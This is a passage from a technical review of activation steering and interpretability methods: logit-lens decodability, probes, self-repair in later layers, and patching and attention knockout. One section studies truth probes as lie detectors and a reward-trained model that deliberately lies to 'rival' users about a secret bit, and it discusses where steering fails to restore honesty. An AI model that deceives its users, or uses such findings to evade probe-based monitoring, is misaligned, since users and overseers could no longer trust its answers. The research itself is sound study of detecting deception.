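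The effect is easier to see in whole sentences. Billa took 20 prompts with the answer "London" and 20 with the answer "Paris", and tried to steer the London prompts towards Paris. Steering at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B left the completions in Billa's examples unchanged. At layer 22, where logit-lens accuracy peaked at 0.20, the steered model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering failed at layer 8 but worked at layer 13, where the model placed the British government in Paris.

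The strength of the added vector could explain part of this. Billa added the difference between the two groups at its natural size. That size can be too small at an early layer but large enough at a later one, as in the doctor example with three contributing layers. Adding a larger vector at layer 13 would test this explanation.

Billa also compared results across 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid. In each of five models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, concepts with higher peak logit-lens accuracy were easier to steer, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, steering towards a continent raised the answer's probability by up to 0.198, and peak accuracy was 0.411. For the pair dangerous and safe, both numbers were about zero.

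### How far the rule extends

Both logit-lens accuracy and the effect of steering rise towards the top of the model, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. Across the five families and 26 layers, the pooled correlation was 0.777. Billa then controlled for layer number and found a partial correlation of 0.507. The partial correlation remained significant in four families but not in geography (0.372, p = 0.067).

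Two simpler measures did almost as well as the logit lens. Billa nudged each layer's activations in random directions and measured how much the output changed. This sensitivity doesn't depend on any particular concept, yet in three of the five families it had a stronger correlation with the steering effect, though a negative one, than logit-lens accuracy did. Always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, achieved all or nearly all of the best possible effect in three families, 92% of it in arithmetic and 79% in geography. On Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens is therefore only slightly better than always steering near the top.

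Another weakness is that the correlations across concepts look strong partly because several concepts had near-zero logit-lens accuracy at every layer and barely responded to steering. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Logit-lens accuracy was also low on prompts that the model answered wrongly, at 0.172 or less in every family. So when a concept has near-zero accuracy at every layer, the model may not give the expected word even without steering, and failing to steer such a concept is weak evidence about a behaviour that a prompt reliably produces.

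The nonlinear readout is also hard to interpret. It answered every geography prompt correctly, while the model answered only 60.1% correctly, so the trained network must have worked out some answers that the model did not produce. It may have learned to map "Paris" to "France". In that case, its success at layer 7 would show that the layer identifies the city, but not that it has retrieved the country.

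A low logit-lens accuracy also doesn't mean that the information is nonlinear, because the lens tests only one linear readout. The tuned lens, which adds a trained linear correction at each layer, raised geography accuracy at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698, but it was a worse guide than the logit lens to where steering works. Steering at the layer where the tuned lens was most accurate achieved only 47% of the best steering effect for sequences, 8% for analogies and none for arithmetic. This supports Billa's view that general readability is not what matters for these vectors.

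Billa makes a similar point with ordinary linear probes, which exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. This accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks because so few prompts had the chosen answer. If the probes separated that answer from all others, always guessing "other" would have scored 97.7% for sequences and about 99% for analogies.

By contrast, vectors that carry a task instead of an answer can steer a model many layers before the answer becomes readable. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 word tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the difference of means between prompts with and without worked examples. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, more than 20 layers before the logit lens could read the answers. Of the 72 combinations of model and task, ten were steerable although the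 lens could not read the answer at any layer. Only three, all in Mistral, were readable but not steerable.

When Nadaf applied the output matrix to the vectors, some with over 90% steering accuracy also favoured an incoherent set of tokens. The approximation C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d) therefore can't explain how they work. Nadaf concludes that they encode an instruction for later layers to carry out. On this account, a vector for "give the antonym" works at early layers because many layers remain to find the antonym. A vector for the answer "cold" works at late layers because little work remains. Vo and colleagues likewise found that an owl preference expressed in one word responded to steering only near the top of Qwen.

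Nadaf's mismatches are partly due to how the comparison was set up. The logit lens was applied to the activations of the unsteered model, which may not have been doing the task, so those activations may not have contained the answer. It also covered only the next token, while the steered model usually had five tokens in which to give the answer. Nadaf also trained a nonlinear probe, which could recover the answer in five of the ten mismatched cases.

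Refusal gives another reason to doubt that a concept must be aligned with the output. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa measured how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful requests from 40 harmless ones. At layers 0 to 2 the separation was 65% to 88%, but steering had no useful effect. At the middle of the model it was 98.8%, and steering worked from there to the top. Separation is not logit-lens accuracy, so success at the middle layer doesn't support the logit-lens rule. It does show that steering with a difference of means can work even when the behaviour has no single answer token that the logit lens could measure.

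Billa's method is most useful when the behaviour is a particular next word. A doctor persona affects word choice throughout a reply, so steering at layer 16 could still work even if logit-lens accuracy there were zero.

### Truth signals and the answers a model gives

Probes that detect whether a statement is true have drawn interest as lie detectors, so researchers have looked closely at whether models use the information these probes detect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the direction of a published truth probe for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was judging factual statements and had been told to answer deceptively.

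They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways. The probe ranking uses |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The model ranking uses the gradient, which is how much the difference between the scores for "True" and "False" changes when the feature changes slightly. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, which is far more than chance would produce but still a small overlap.

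Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions from the activation. The percentages show how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 13.0% |
| 54 features high in both rankings | 26.9% |
| Features high in the probe ranking only | 6.1% |
| Random features | 1.0% |

Features that were high only in the probe ranking affected the probe's reading much more than the shared features did, but affected the answers less. When Tiwari and colleagues built the rankings on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

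The paper's title overstates its result. The probe ranking ignores how active a feature is, so it can include features that align closely with the probe but rarely contribute to its reading. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's reading, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, more than removing 16 shared features did. The probe was therefore a reasonable guide to what the model used, once they accounted for activity. However, removing the features did not make the model more honest. When they removed the 16 shared features, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False".

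In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a case where the model has to use the truth to lie. The system prompt gives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. A copy of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards, learned to tell allies the bit and rivals the opposite. It lied on every rival trial, which it could not have done without using the bit somewhere in its computation.

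Jayabahu trained two probes for the bit and tested them on rival trials using AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trial with bit 1 than to one with bit 0. Random guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000. A probe trained only on ally trials scored about 0.006 at the final layer, so it ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. The true bit and the required answer always match on ally trials, so this probe could have learned either, and on rival trials its scores tracked the answer. It would fail the test for strong decodability that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose.

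At layer 32 of 42, Jayabahu added the direction from the mixed probe, which reads the bit perfectly. Pushes of up to about 9% of the residual stream's median length made none of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. The unsteered model never answered rivals truthfully either, so the test could have detected only an increase. Small pushes also had no clear effect in another copy of Gemma, which lied because of an instruction and was truthful to rivals about 20% of the time.

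Larger pushes had mixed results. In the reward-trained Gemma, pushes of up to 1.35 times the residual length made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Qwen2.5-14B, trained in the same way, did not respond at layer 32 to a push of 1.09 times the residual length, but at 2.18 times it answered truthfully on 56.9% of the trials where the bit was 1. In the instructed Gemma, the mixed probe's direction moved the truthful share of those trials between 36.5% and 52.4%. The ally-only probe was a much worse readout of the truth, but its direction moved that share between 16.1% and 92.9%.

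At layer 24 of the instructed Gemma, once the push reached 0.92 times the residual length, both directions gave complete control over which answer the model gave, but not over whether it was honest. A push towards 1 made the model answer 1 on every rival trial, which was truthful when the bit was 1 and false when it was 0.

One possible explanation is that by layer 32 the model has already combined the bit with the user's role to get its answer. The bit would then still be present but no longer used, while the ally-only direction would be closer to the answer. Jayabahu's experiments do not establish this. Neither direction had much effect at layer 40, so closeness to the answer cannot fully explain the results.

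Removing the mixed probe's direction also left the model's behaviour unchanged, but this doesn't show that the model ignores the bit. A new probe still recovered the bit perfectly after that, and removing up to eight dimensions never eliminated it completely. The bit was available along many directions, so later layers could have used the others.

### Used information that a constant vector cannot change

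A layer can fail to respond to an added vector even when the model does use the vector's direction. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. They took the difference between mean text and mean image representations, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction v, and removed this direction from each activation:

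h′ = h − (h·v)v

At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy on text-only navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. The model evidently uses the direction to solve navigation puzzles, but adding a fixed multiple of v to every token did not reliably restore the lost accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the information lies in how the amount of v varies from token to token. If two tokens have amounts a and b along v, adding βv to both gives a + β and b + β, so the difference between them stays the same. Removing the component along v sets both amounts to zero, which eliminates the difference. Adding a constant vector can therefore fail to steer the model even at a layer that carries the information and uses it.

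BAGEL, another of their models, is the opposite case. A probe along one direction, taken from the part of the model that interprets images, read spatial information with 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not lower performance on spatial puzzles more than on other tasks. Removing up to 32 dimensions did lower performance on the puzzles, but lowered it at least as much on the other tasks, so the spatial information seems to share those dimensions with general abilities.

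### Information at one position and control at another

In a counting model, the places where a probe best reads the count often differ from those where changing the activations most affects the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 shapes. The model treats each small square of the image as a token and computes its answer from an extra CLS token, which collects information from the others. They trained probes to read the count from different tokens and used activation patching to test which tokens affected the answer.

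| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a shape | Hard to read, but patching changes the answer | Over 90% readable, but patching has no effect |
| CLS token | Over 90% readable, but patching has no effect | Readable, and patching changes the answer |

In one test, two images contained the same small square, but one also contained a rectangle. Huang and Chang copied the square's middle-layer activation from the two-shape image into the run on the one-shape image. The model then answered 2, so the square's activation must already have contained something about the other shape.

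The shape tokens lose their influence near the top because the model computes its answer only from the CLS token. Once attention has finished copying information from the shape tokens, changing them can't affect the answer, however clearly they encode the count. Similarly, changing a language model's last-layer output at any position but the last can't affect its prediction of the next token.

Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token has little influence in the middle layers because attention is still writing to it. A patch there inserts the count from the other image, but later layers keep adding information from the shapes in the original image. They describe this account as preliminary.

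The mismatch may be smaller than it looks in the table. The probes had to identify the exact count from ten possibilities, while changing an answer from 1 to 2 may require only a rough signal that there is more than one shape. Patching the rectangle's token from an image with three shapes into a run where only the rectangle was present raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which fits a rough signal better than an exact count. The study also used one small model and 20 pairs of images, but the limits on where a token can still affect the answer follow from the architecture.

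## Can later layers cancel or ignore the change?

A vector added at layer 16 of a 32-layer model passes through 16 more layers before it affects the next token. Those layers can weaken its effect, counteract it or change its direction. Even when the vector changes the text, the model sometimes abandons what it has written and starts again.

### A fixed vector in a growing stream

Attention and feed-forward networks read the residual stream only after a normalisation step, and so does the output matrix. A common version, RMSNorm, is

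RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / σ(h), with σ(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

where d is the number of entries in h, g is a learned list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Dividing by σ(h) gives every input the same length before the weights apply. Doubling h therefore changes nothing that the next part of the model reads, and a steering vector matters only through its size relative to the rest of the stream.

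Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter adds a vector of length 5 where the stream has length 50, so the vector is 10% as long as the stream. The stream usually gets longer with depth because every layer adds to it. If its length is 200 near the top, the same vector is only 2.5% as long, unless later layers amplify it. To keep it at 10%, they would have to add another 15 units in the same direction.

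The effect also depends on the vector's angle to the stream. If the vector points exactly along the stream, the stream's length goes from 50 to 55, but after normalisation the next layer receives the same input as before. A vector at a right angle turns the stream by about 5.7° where it is added and by about 1.4° where the stream has length 200.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found a case where normalisation seems to block a steering vector. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B (layers numbered 0 to 27), steering raised the average score on six benchmarks from 14.3% to between 35% and 40% at most layers, but to only about 21% at layers 23 and 24. Inserting the layer-24 vector just after the normalisation at the entrance to layer 25 closed most of the gap. The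 test doesn't show whether normalisation made the vector too small or the weights g suppressed the direction needed for the improvement.

Normalisation also limits how much later layers can cancel. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the steered stream at the top of the model as

h_top(α) = h + αv + R(α)

where h is the unsteered stream at the steered layer and R(α) is everything that the layers above it write. Those layers read only normalised inputs, so R(α) stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. If they could write at most 300 units in total (again invented), they could cancel at most 300 units of a vector 1,000 units long. Later layers therefore can't cancel a vector at every strength. But an enormous vector also swamps h, and the token scores then depend on the vector and hardly at all on the prompt. The argument applies only at the positions where the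 experimenter adds the vector, because other positions receive its effect through attention.

Later layers can also strengthen the effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, works out what an attention head does with a steering vector. Suppose the vector adds the same amount u to the value at every position, and the attention weights a_j don't change. The head's output o then becomes

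Σ a_j (v_j + u) / Σ a_j = o + u

so the head passes on the same extra amount wherever it attends. After the head's output matrix, this amount may point along the original vector, against it or in some other direction.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the final layer made steering more effective. The vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for the second-to-last layer scored 36.9%. When the vector bypassed the final layer's computation, it did only about as well as a vector trained for the final layer's output, which scored 29.4%.

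### Components that push back

Most of the evidence that later layers counteract a change comes from ablation, where an experimenter deletes a component's output or replaces it with the output from another prompt. The best-known early work is *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). They ablated the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, one at a time, in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact.

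For each part, they compared two effects on the score of the model's top token. The direct effect is what the part's output contributes when the output matrix is applied directly to it. The total effect is how far the score falls when they ablate the part and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

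When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention at one layer, later layers made up some of the loss. In one example, ablating the attention at layer 18 increased the contribution from the attention at layer 20. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues called the attention response the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

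Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components involved already oppose the signal in the unedited model, although the effect's name suggests a backup that starts working when something else fails. In their view, ablation merely gives these components less to oppose. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in a single fact.

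In every model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. A neuron here is a unit of a feed-forward network that multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation. If the activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, the experimenters can set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its ordinary value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement is true, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. Deleting a neuron also sets a dose, but that dose depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt.

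At each dose, the experimenters measured how much units in later layers supported the correct answer. They gave a unit the activation it has on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how far the score of the correct answer fell relative to the wrong one. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should contribute a constant amount at first and then suddenly more. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contributions instead lay close to a straight line:

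E(λ) = c + γλ

A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which supports the verdict less as the signal gets stronger. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of the 81 units tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

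One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B. In the unedited model, it worked against the correct answers, contributing about −2.1 summed over the true and false statements. With the main neurons at λ = −1, it supported the correct answers by about 1.1. The neuron was responding to the signal in both cases, but an experimenter who saw only the second figure might think it had started compensating for the edit.

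Normalisation could produce a similar illusion. Deleting a large output shortens the stream, so normalisation enlarges the signals that remain. Ahmad and colleagues measured this effect for a prominent counterweight in each of three models, and it explained at most 4.5% of the change. Adding a vector usually lengthens the stream, so normalisation shrinks the other signals. For example, adding a vector of length 50 at right angles to a stream of length 50 gives a length of about 71, and normalisation then reduces every other signal to about 71% of its former size.

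Counterweights probably don't explain all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs raise or lower the scores of words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about the whole model. They studied one task at one answer token. They also checked a circuit in GPT-2 Small where earlier work had reported backup heads, and seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line rule. McGrath and colleagues had already described the late feed-forward networks as erasing part of the signal, so the two accounts differ mainly over the attention that seems to take over.

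### Adding a signal and deleting one

A backup and a counterweight affect steering differently. In the invented example below, a component writes 10 units of a signal. The backup supplies 7 units only if the component's signal is missing. The counterweight removes 0.7 units for every unit present.

| Response of later layers | Signal in the unedited model | After deleting the component | After adding 10 units |
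|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Backup | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| Counterweight | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Deleting the component causes a loss of 3 units whether there is a backup or a counterweight, so we can't distinguish them by ablation alone. We can distinguish them by adding 10 units. All 10 get through if there is a backup, because nothing is missing for it to replace, but only 3 get through if there is a counterweight.

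The closest test to steering uses doses below −1, which push a neuron past its partner's value and so add a large multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. At λ = −3, Gemma's verdicts reversed, and it favoured "False" on true statements by 0.83. This preference grew to 1.90 when Ahmad and colleagues also gave the layer-38 counterweight its value from the partner statement, so the counterweight had been reducing the reversal without preventing it. For most units, the response also levelled off beyond λ = −1, so a larger share of a very strong push would get through.

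This is still indirect evidence about steering. Ahmad and colleagues changed individual neurons instead of adding a difference of means, and they never raised a neuron's signal above its normal level, so their experiments don't show how strongly later layers would oppose a doctor vector. The model's weights give a hint, because units that read more directly from a neuron's output direction tended to respond more strongly (rank correlation 0.73). But how directly a unit reads from that direction doesn't show whether it will oppose the signal or pass it on.

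If later layers cancel a fixed fraction of the steering vector, they should weaken steering without blocking it. For example, if they remove 70% of the vector, making it about 3.3 times as long would restore the intended effect. This kind of cancellation could therefore explain why steering has no effect at one strength, but probably not why it keeps having no effect as the strength increases, unless the text becomes incoherent first.

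### A vector that changes direction

Looking for a known steering direction in a later layer can be a misleading way to check whether an early vector still has an effect, as vectors for mathematical reasoning show. Sinii and colleagues tracked the shift that each vector produced as it passed through Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and compared it with the vector they had trained separately for each later layer.

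The shift produced by the layer-10 vector quickly became less similar to the trained vectors at later layers. The cosine similarity was 0.51 at layer 11, 0.24 at layer 14 and 0.09 at layer 19. Yet steering at layer 10 and at layer 19 gave similar scores, 37.2% and 38.4%, so the early vector kept its effect without turning into the later vector.

By the final layer, the effects had become similar again. The average shifts from vectors added at any two layers between 0 and 26 had cosine similarities of at least 0.75. Different vectors therefore seem to produce much the same result in different ways. But similar average shifts don't prove that the vectors improve reasoning in the same way. The shifts also fell into two groups, one from vectors added at layers 0 to 17 and one from vectors added at layers 18 to 26.

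The directions within a layer were not interchangeable. Sinii and colleagues trained a new vector at each of layers 14 and 15, constrained to be at right angles to the original, and neither worked as well as the original. So a vector from an early layer can end up at right angles to a later layer's vector and still work, but not just any direction at right angles will.

The final layer's vector worked in yet another way, and its output shift had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the others. It mainly raised the probability that an answer began with "To", and adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three quarters of the same gain. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning under steering can therefore come from a different first word. The same vector in Llama-3.1-8B had a much weaker effect.

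*Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect injected concepts, also found that later layers change a vector's direction. Between layers 28 and 41, the shifts produced by 18 concepts all moved towards one direction associated with detection. Ablating the five most important attention heads at any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%, so detection doesn't seem to depend on a small group of heads in a single layer.

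### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A steering vector can also change the start of a reply before the model corrects itself a few sentences later. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied this with 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. To steer models away from the question, they added an unrelated sparse-autoencoder direction at every token of the reply. They set the strength so that the first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100.

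In one reply, Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards body positions and began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better answer, which scored 75 out of 100. The steering vector was still active during this second attempt, which included an irrelevant mention of a law of optics.

McKenzie and colleagues counted a reply as a recovery only if it explicitly started again and its last attempt scored higher than its first. They tested each model on about 4,500 to 4,950 replies.

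| Model | Layer steered | Share of the way through the model | Replies that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 41% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 59% | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22 | 48% | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 62% | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 62% | under 1% |

Without steering, none of 7,892 replies started again, so the restarts were a response to steering. The largest model's higher rate is harder to interpret, because it may reflect the model's size, its training or the earlier layer at which it was steered. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 33 for this model after seeing that it gave clearer recoveries, although the autoencoder came from layer 50. For Gemma-2-27B, they compared two layers and chose the one with more recoveries. They acknowledge that choosing layers this way could introduce bias, and suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to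 process and correct the change. The mismatch between the steering layer and the autoencoder's layer is less of a concern, because vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate (3.6%) at layer 33.

To look for internal causes, the researchers found 26 autoencoder features whose activity differed between replies that matched their question and replies paired with the wrong question. Setting these features to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. So the chosen features contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them. About half of the 26 features were more active when the text was on topic, so they don't simply detect mistakes.

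The model may not need to detect the vector to correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic beginnings of steered replies and had the model continue them without steering. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matched steered runs. About 95% of those attempts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic text alone is evidently enough to trigger a correction, and the active vector makes recovery harder.

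Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, since the vector keeps pushing the model off topic. In 447 recovered replies, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When the model instead continued an equally long on-topic passage under steering, its continuation scored 30.4, and without such a passage it scored 8.7. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The comparison probably exaggerates the other half, because they selected the 447 replies for having recovered but did not select the other continuations that way.

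This kind of resistance differs from cancellation inside the network. If later layers cancel a vector before the model chooses a token, the effect never appears in the text. In a recovery, the vector has already changed earlier tokens, and the model reads those tokens through attention before correcting itself. Scoring a single answer token can't detect a recovery, and scoring only the end of a long reply could make one look like a failure to steer. Explicit recoveries are too rare in these models to turn a strong average effect into a null result, though the 3.8% excludes any reply that returned to the question without saying so.

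## How can one find where the behaviour is carried?

A steering test checks one guess about where the doctor persona lies. To trace the route the instruction takes through the model, an experimenter has to take runs in which the prompt succeeds and either remove parts of them or copy parts of them into unprompted runs. These experiments take more work, so it makes sense to narrow the search with easier methods first.

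### Sweeps, controls and probes

The useful first step that takes the least compute is a steering sweep over layers and strengths. If necessary, the experimenter can shorten the sweep by ranking the layers by alignment. At each setting, the experimenter should also add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, to measure how much any push of that size changes the model's output.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, ran this control on questions whose answers have changed, such as who leads a company. In the cases they selected, the model preferred the old name by default but could produce the new one. Putting a date in the prompt made it prefer the new name 61% to 81% of the time. The steering vector was the average change in activations caused by adding such a date. The table shows the share of cases in which steering at one chosen layer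 switched the model to the new name.

| Model | Steering vector | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 31.2% |

Almost any vector of that length would have produced most of the apparent success in Mistral and Llama. The score only compares the probabilities of two names, so when these are close, a vector that disturbs both can change which name is more likely. Without the random vectors for comparison, the 29% and 38% in these two models would have looked like modest successes.

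A sweep over layers finds where a steering vector works, but the model may not use those layers when it follows a prompt. Probes and the logit lens find layers where information is readable, whether or not the model uses it. To find where the model itself carries the behaviour, the experimenter has to change the activations that a real prompt produces.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching, on which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give practical advice in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, copies activations from a run with the doctor instruction into a run without it. Repeating this for every layer and token position gives a grid of results, each of which can be scored as

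recovered effect = (patched − baseline) / (prompted − baseline)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it had the full effect of the prompt. The three quantities can be behaviour rates or any other measure of the output. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, uses the difference between the scores of two answers, A and B. It also counts an answer as switched only if A and B together keep at least 30% of the probability. Otherwise, a patch that disrupts the output could be mistaken for one that changes the model's choice.

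The choice of measure and baseline prompt can affect which layers look important. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that varying these could lead to quite different conclusions about the same model. Deleting a persona instruction to create the baseline also moves every later token to an earlier position. Replacing it with a neutral instruction of equal length, such as "answer as a person", avoids this.

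*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, includes a simple check on the software: a patch that replaces nothing must reproduce the original probability exactly. It also copies in the other direction, from the run without the instruction into the run with it. Inserting prompted activations tests whether they are enough to produce the behaviour, while overwriting them tests whether the behaviour depends on them. If two layers each carry a complete signal, inserting either one works, but removing either one does nothing. If the behaviour needs both, neither insertion works, but each removal does damage. (Self-repair can make a removal look harmless as well.)

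The same study patches either the whole residual stream after a layer or only the output of that layer's attention. The residual stream holds everything accumulated so far, so patching it can show that the signal has arrived by layer 20. Patching the attention output tests whether layer 20's attention supplies the signal.

The grid of recovery scores is more informative than its average, because a mean over layers can't distinguish an effect concentrated at particular layers from one spread over many. In a 32-layer model, full recovery at one layer and none elsewhere gives a mean of 0.03, and so does a recovery of 0.03 at every layer. In Nadaf's patching experiments with function vectors, mean recovery was 0.275 to 0.295 in the Llama models and 0.101 in an instruction-tuned Gemma. Nadaf suggests that the effect is concentrated at particular layers in Llama and spread over many in Gemma, but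 the means alone can't show this.

### Why a patch at the last layer always works

As with the yardstick patch Shih and colleagues used, copying the last layer's output at the last position reproduces the prompted probabilities exactly, wherever the signal came from. Copying every position of any single layer does the same, because the layers above then receive the same input as in the prompted run.

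Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove both statements, the second for prompts of equal length whose tokens line up. They call such a set of activations a complete cut because every path from the prompt to the output passes through it. The recovered effect at a complete cut is always 1, so it doesn't show where the behaviour is carried.

To find where the behaviour is carried, the experimenter has to copy only some of the activations. One option is to copy those at positions both prompts share, such as the question and the reply, but not those at the instruction's positions. If the patch is at layer 16, later layers can no longer attend to the doctor instruction, so any recovered effect comes from information that had already reached the shared positions by layer 16.

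Patching some of a model's activations can move its answer further than changing the whole input does, and the effects of patching different places need not add up to the full effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of movie reviews that differ in two words. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. In Pythia-410m, patching both words at layer 14 or 15 moved it about 1.2 times as far as changing the entire review did.

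The last-layer problem also affects how to interpret a peak in the patching results. Hossain and colleagues copied the last prompt token's activation from the dated prompt into the undated one, one layer at a time. At the best layer, the patch switched the preferred name in 72% to 85% of cases. That layer was 23 of 28 in both Qwen models, 30 of 32 in Mistral and 31 of 32 in Llama. They conclude that the preference depends on a region in the upper layers. But in all four models, the near-peak region appears to run up to the final layer, where this patch must reproduce the dated prompt's probabilities for the first token of the answer. The region's lower edge is more informative, because it marks the depth by which the last token's activation contains most of the information required to produce the new name. This edge is at layer 18 in Mistral and at layer 22 or 23 in the others.

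### Blocking attention to the instruction

Attention blocking, also known as attention knockout, keeps the instruction in the prompt but stops later tokens from reading it at chosen layers. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), a study of how instructions decide whether a model relies on text or another kind of input, writes the relevant part of a head's computation as

softmax(qKᵀ / √d + M) V

Here K and V hold the keys and values of all positions. The mask M is normally 0 for the current and earlier tokens and −∞ for later ones. To block the instruction, the experimenter also sets the mask entries for its tokens to −∞. Those tokens then get zero weight, and the remaining tokens share all the attention.

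Blocking one layer may do little, because the token can read the same information at the next layer. Experimenters therefore often block several adjacent layers together, in every head. *Instruction Anchor* uses windows of three layers, while *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses overlapping windows of four. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which examines models that control robots, compares windows with single layers and with the whole model. If blocking all layers destroys the behaviour but blocking any single window does little, it treats the pathway as probably spread over many layers. If blocking one narrow window causes a large drop, those layers are a candidate bottleneck. Small effects from every window can also mean that several parts of the model each read the full instruction, so the behaviour survives when any one of them is blocked.

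Varying where the blocked range of layers starts and ends can show when the model has finished reading. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied trigger words that make a model change language, by setting the triggers' entries in the key-value cache to zero. Any range that started at layer 0 suppressed the trigger, however short it was. When the range was extended downwards from the top layer, the signal weakened gradually until the range reached layer 17. The study identifies layers 0 and 17 as the critical points. Setting an entry to zero differs slightly from blocking it, because a key of zero still gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 before normalisation and so takes some attention away from the other entries.

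Information can also reach the reply through intermediate tokens when the direct route is blocked. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested a model that handles both images and text by having it report a letter shown in a picture. The experimenters stopped 32 attention heads from attending to the picture at the colon where the answer begins, yet 88.2% of the answers survived. Blocking further heads there lowered this only to between 82.1% and 86.2%. Tokens before the colon already carried information about the letter, and the model passed it from them to the colon. A doctor instruction can reach the reply through the question in the same way, so the experimenter should block both the question's and the reply's access to the instruction. Blocking access to an equal number of unrelated prompt tokens helps control for damage caused by the blocking itself.

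### Single paths and gradient estimates

Patching an attention head changes the input of everything above it. Path patching, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as patching the connections between components, tests one route at a time. Suppose that a head in layer 18 seems to write a doctor signal that the feed-forward network in layer 24 reads. The experimenter gives that network the input

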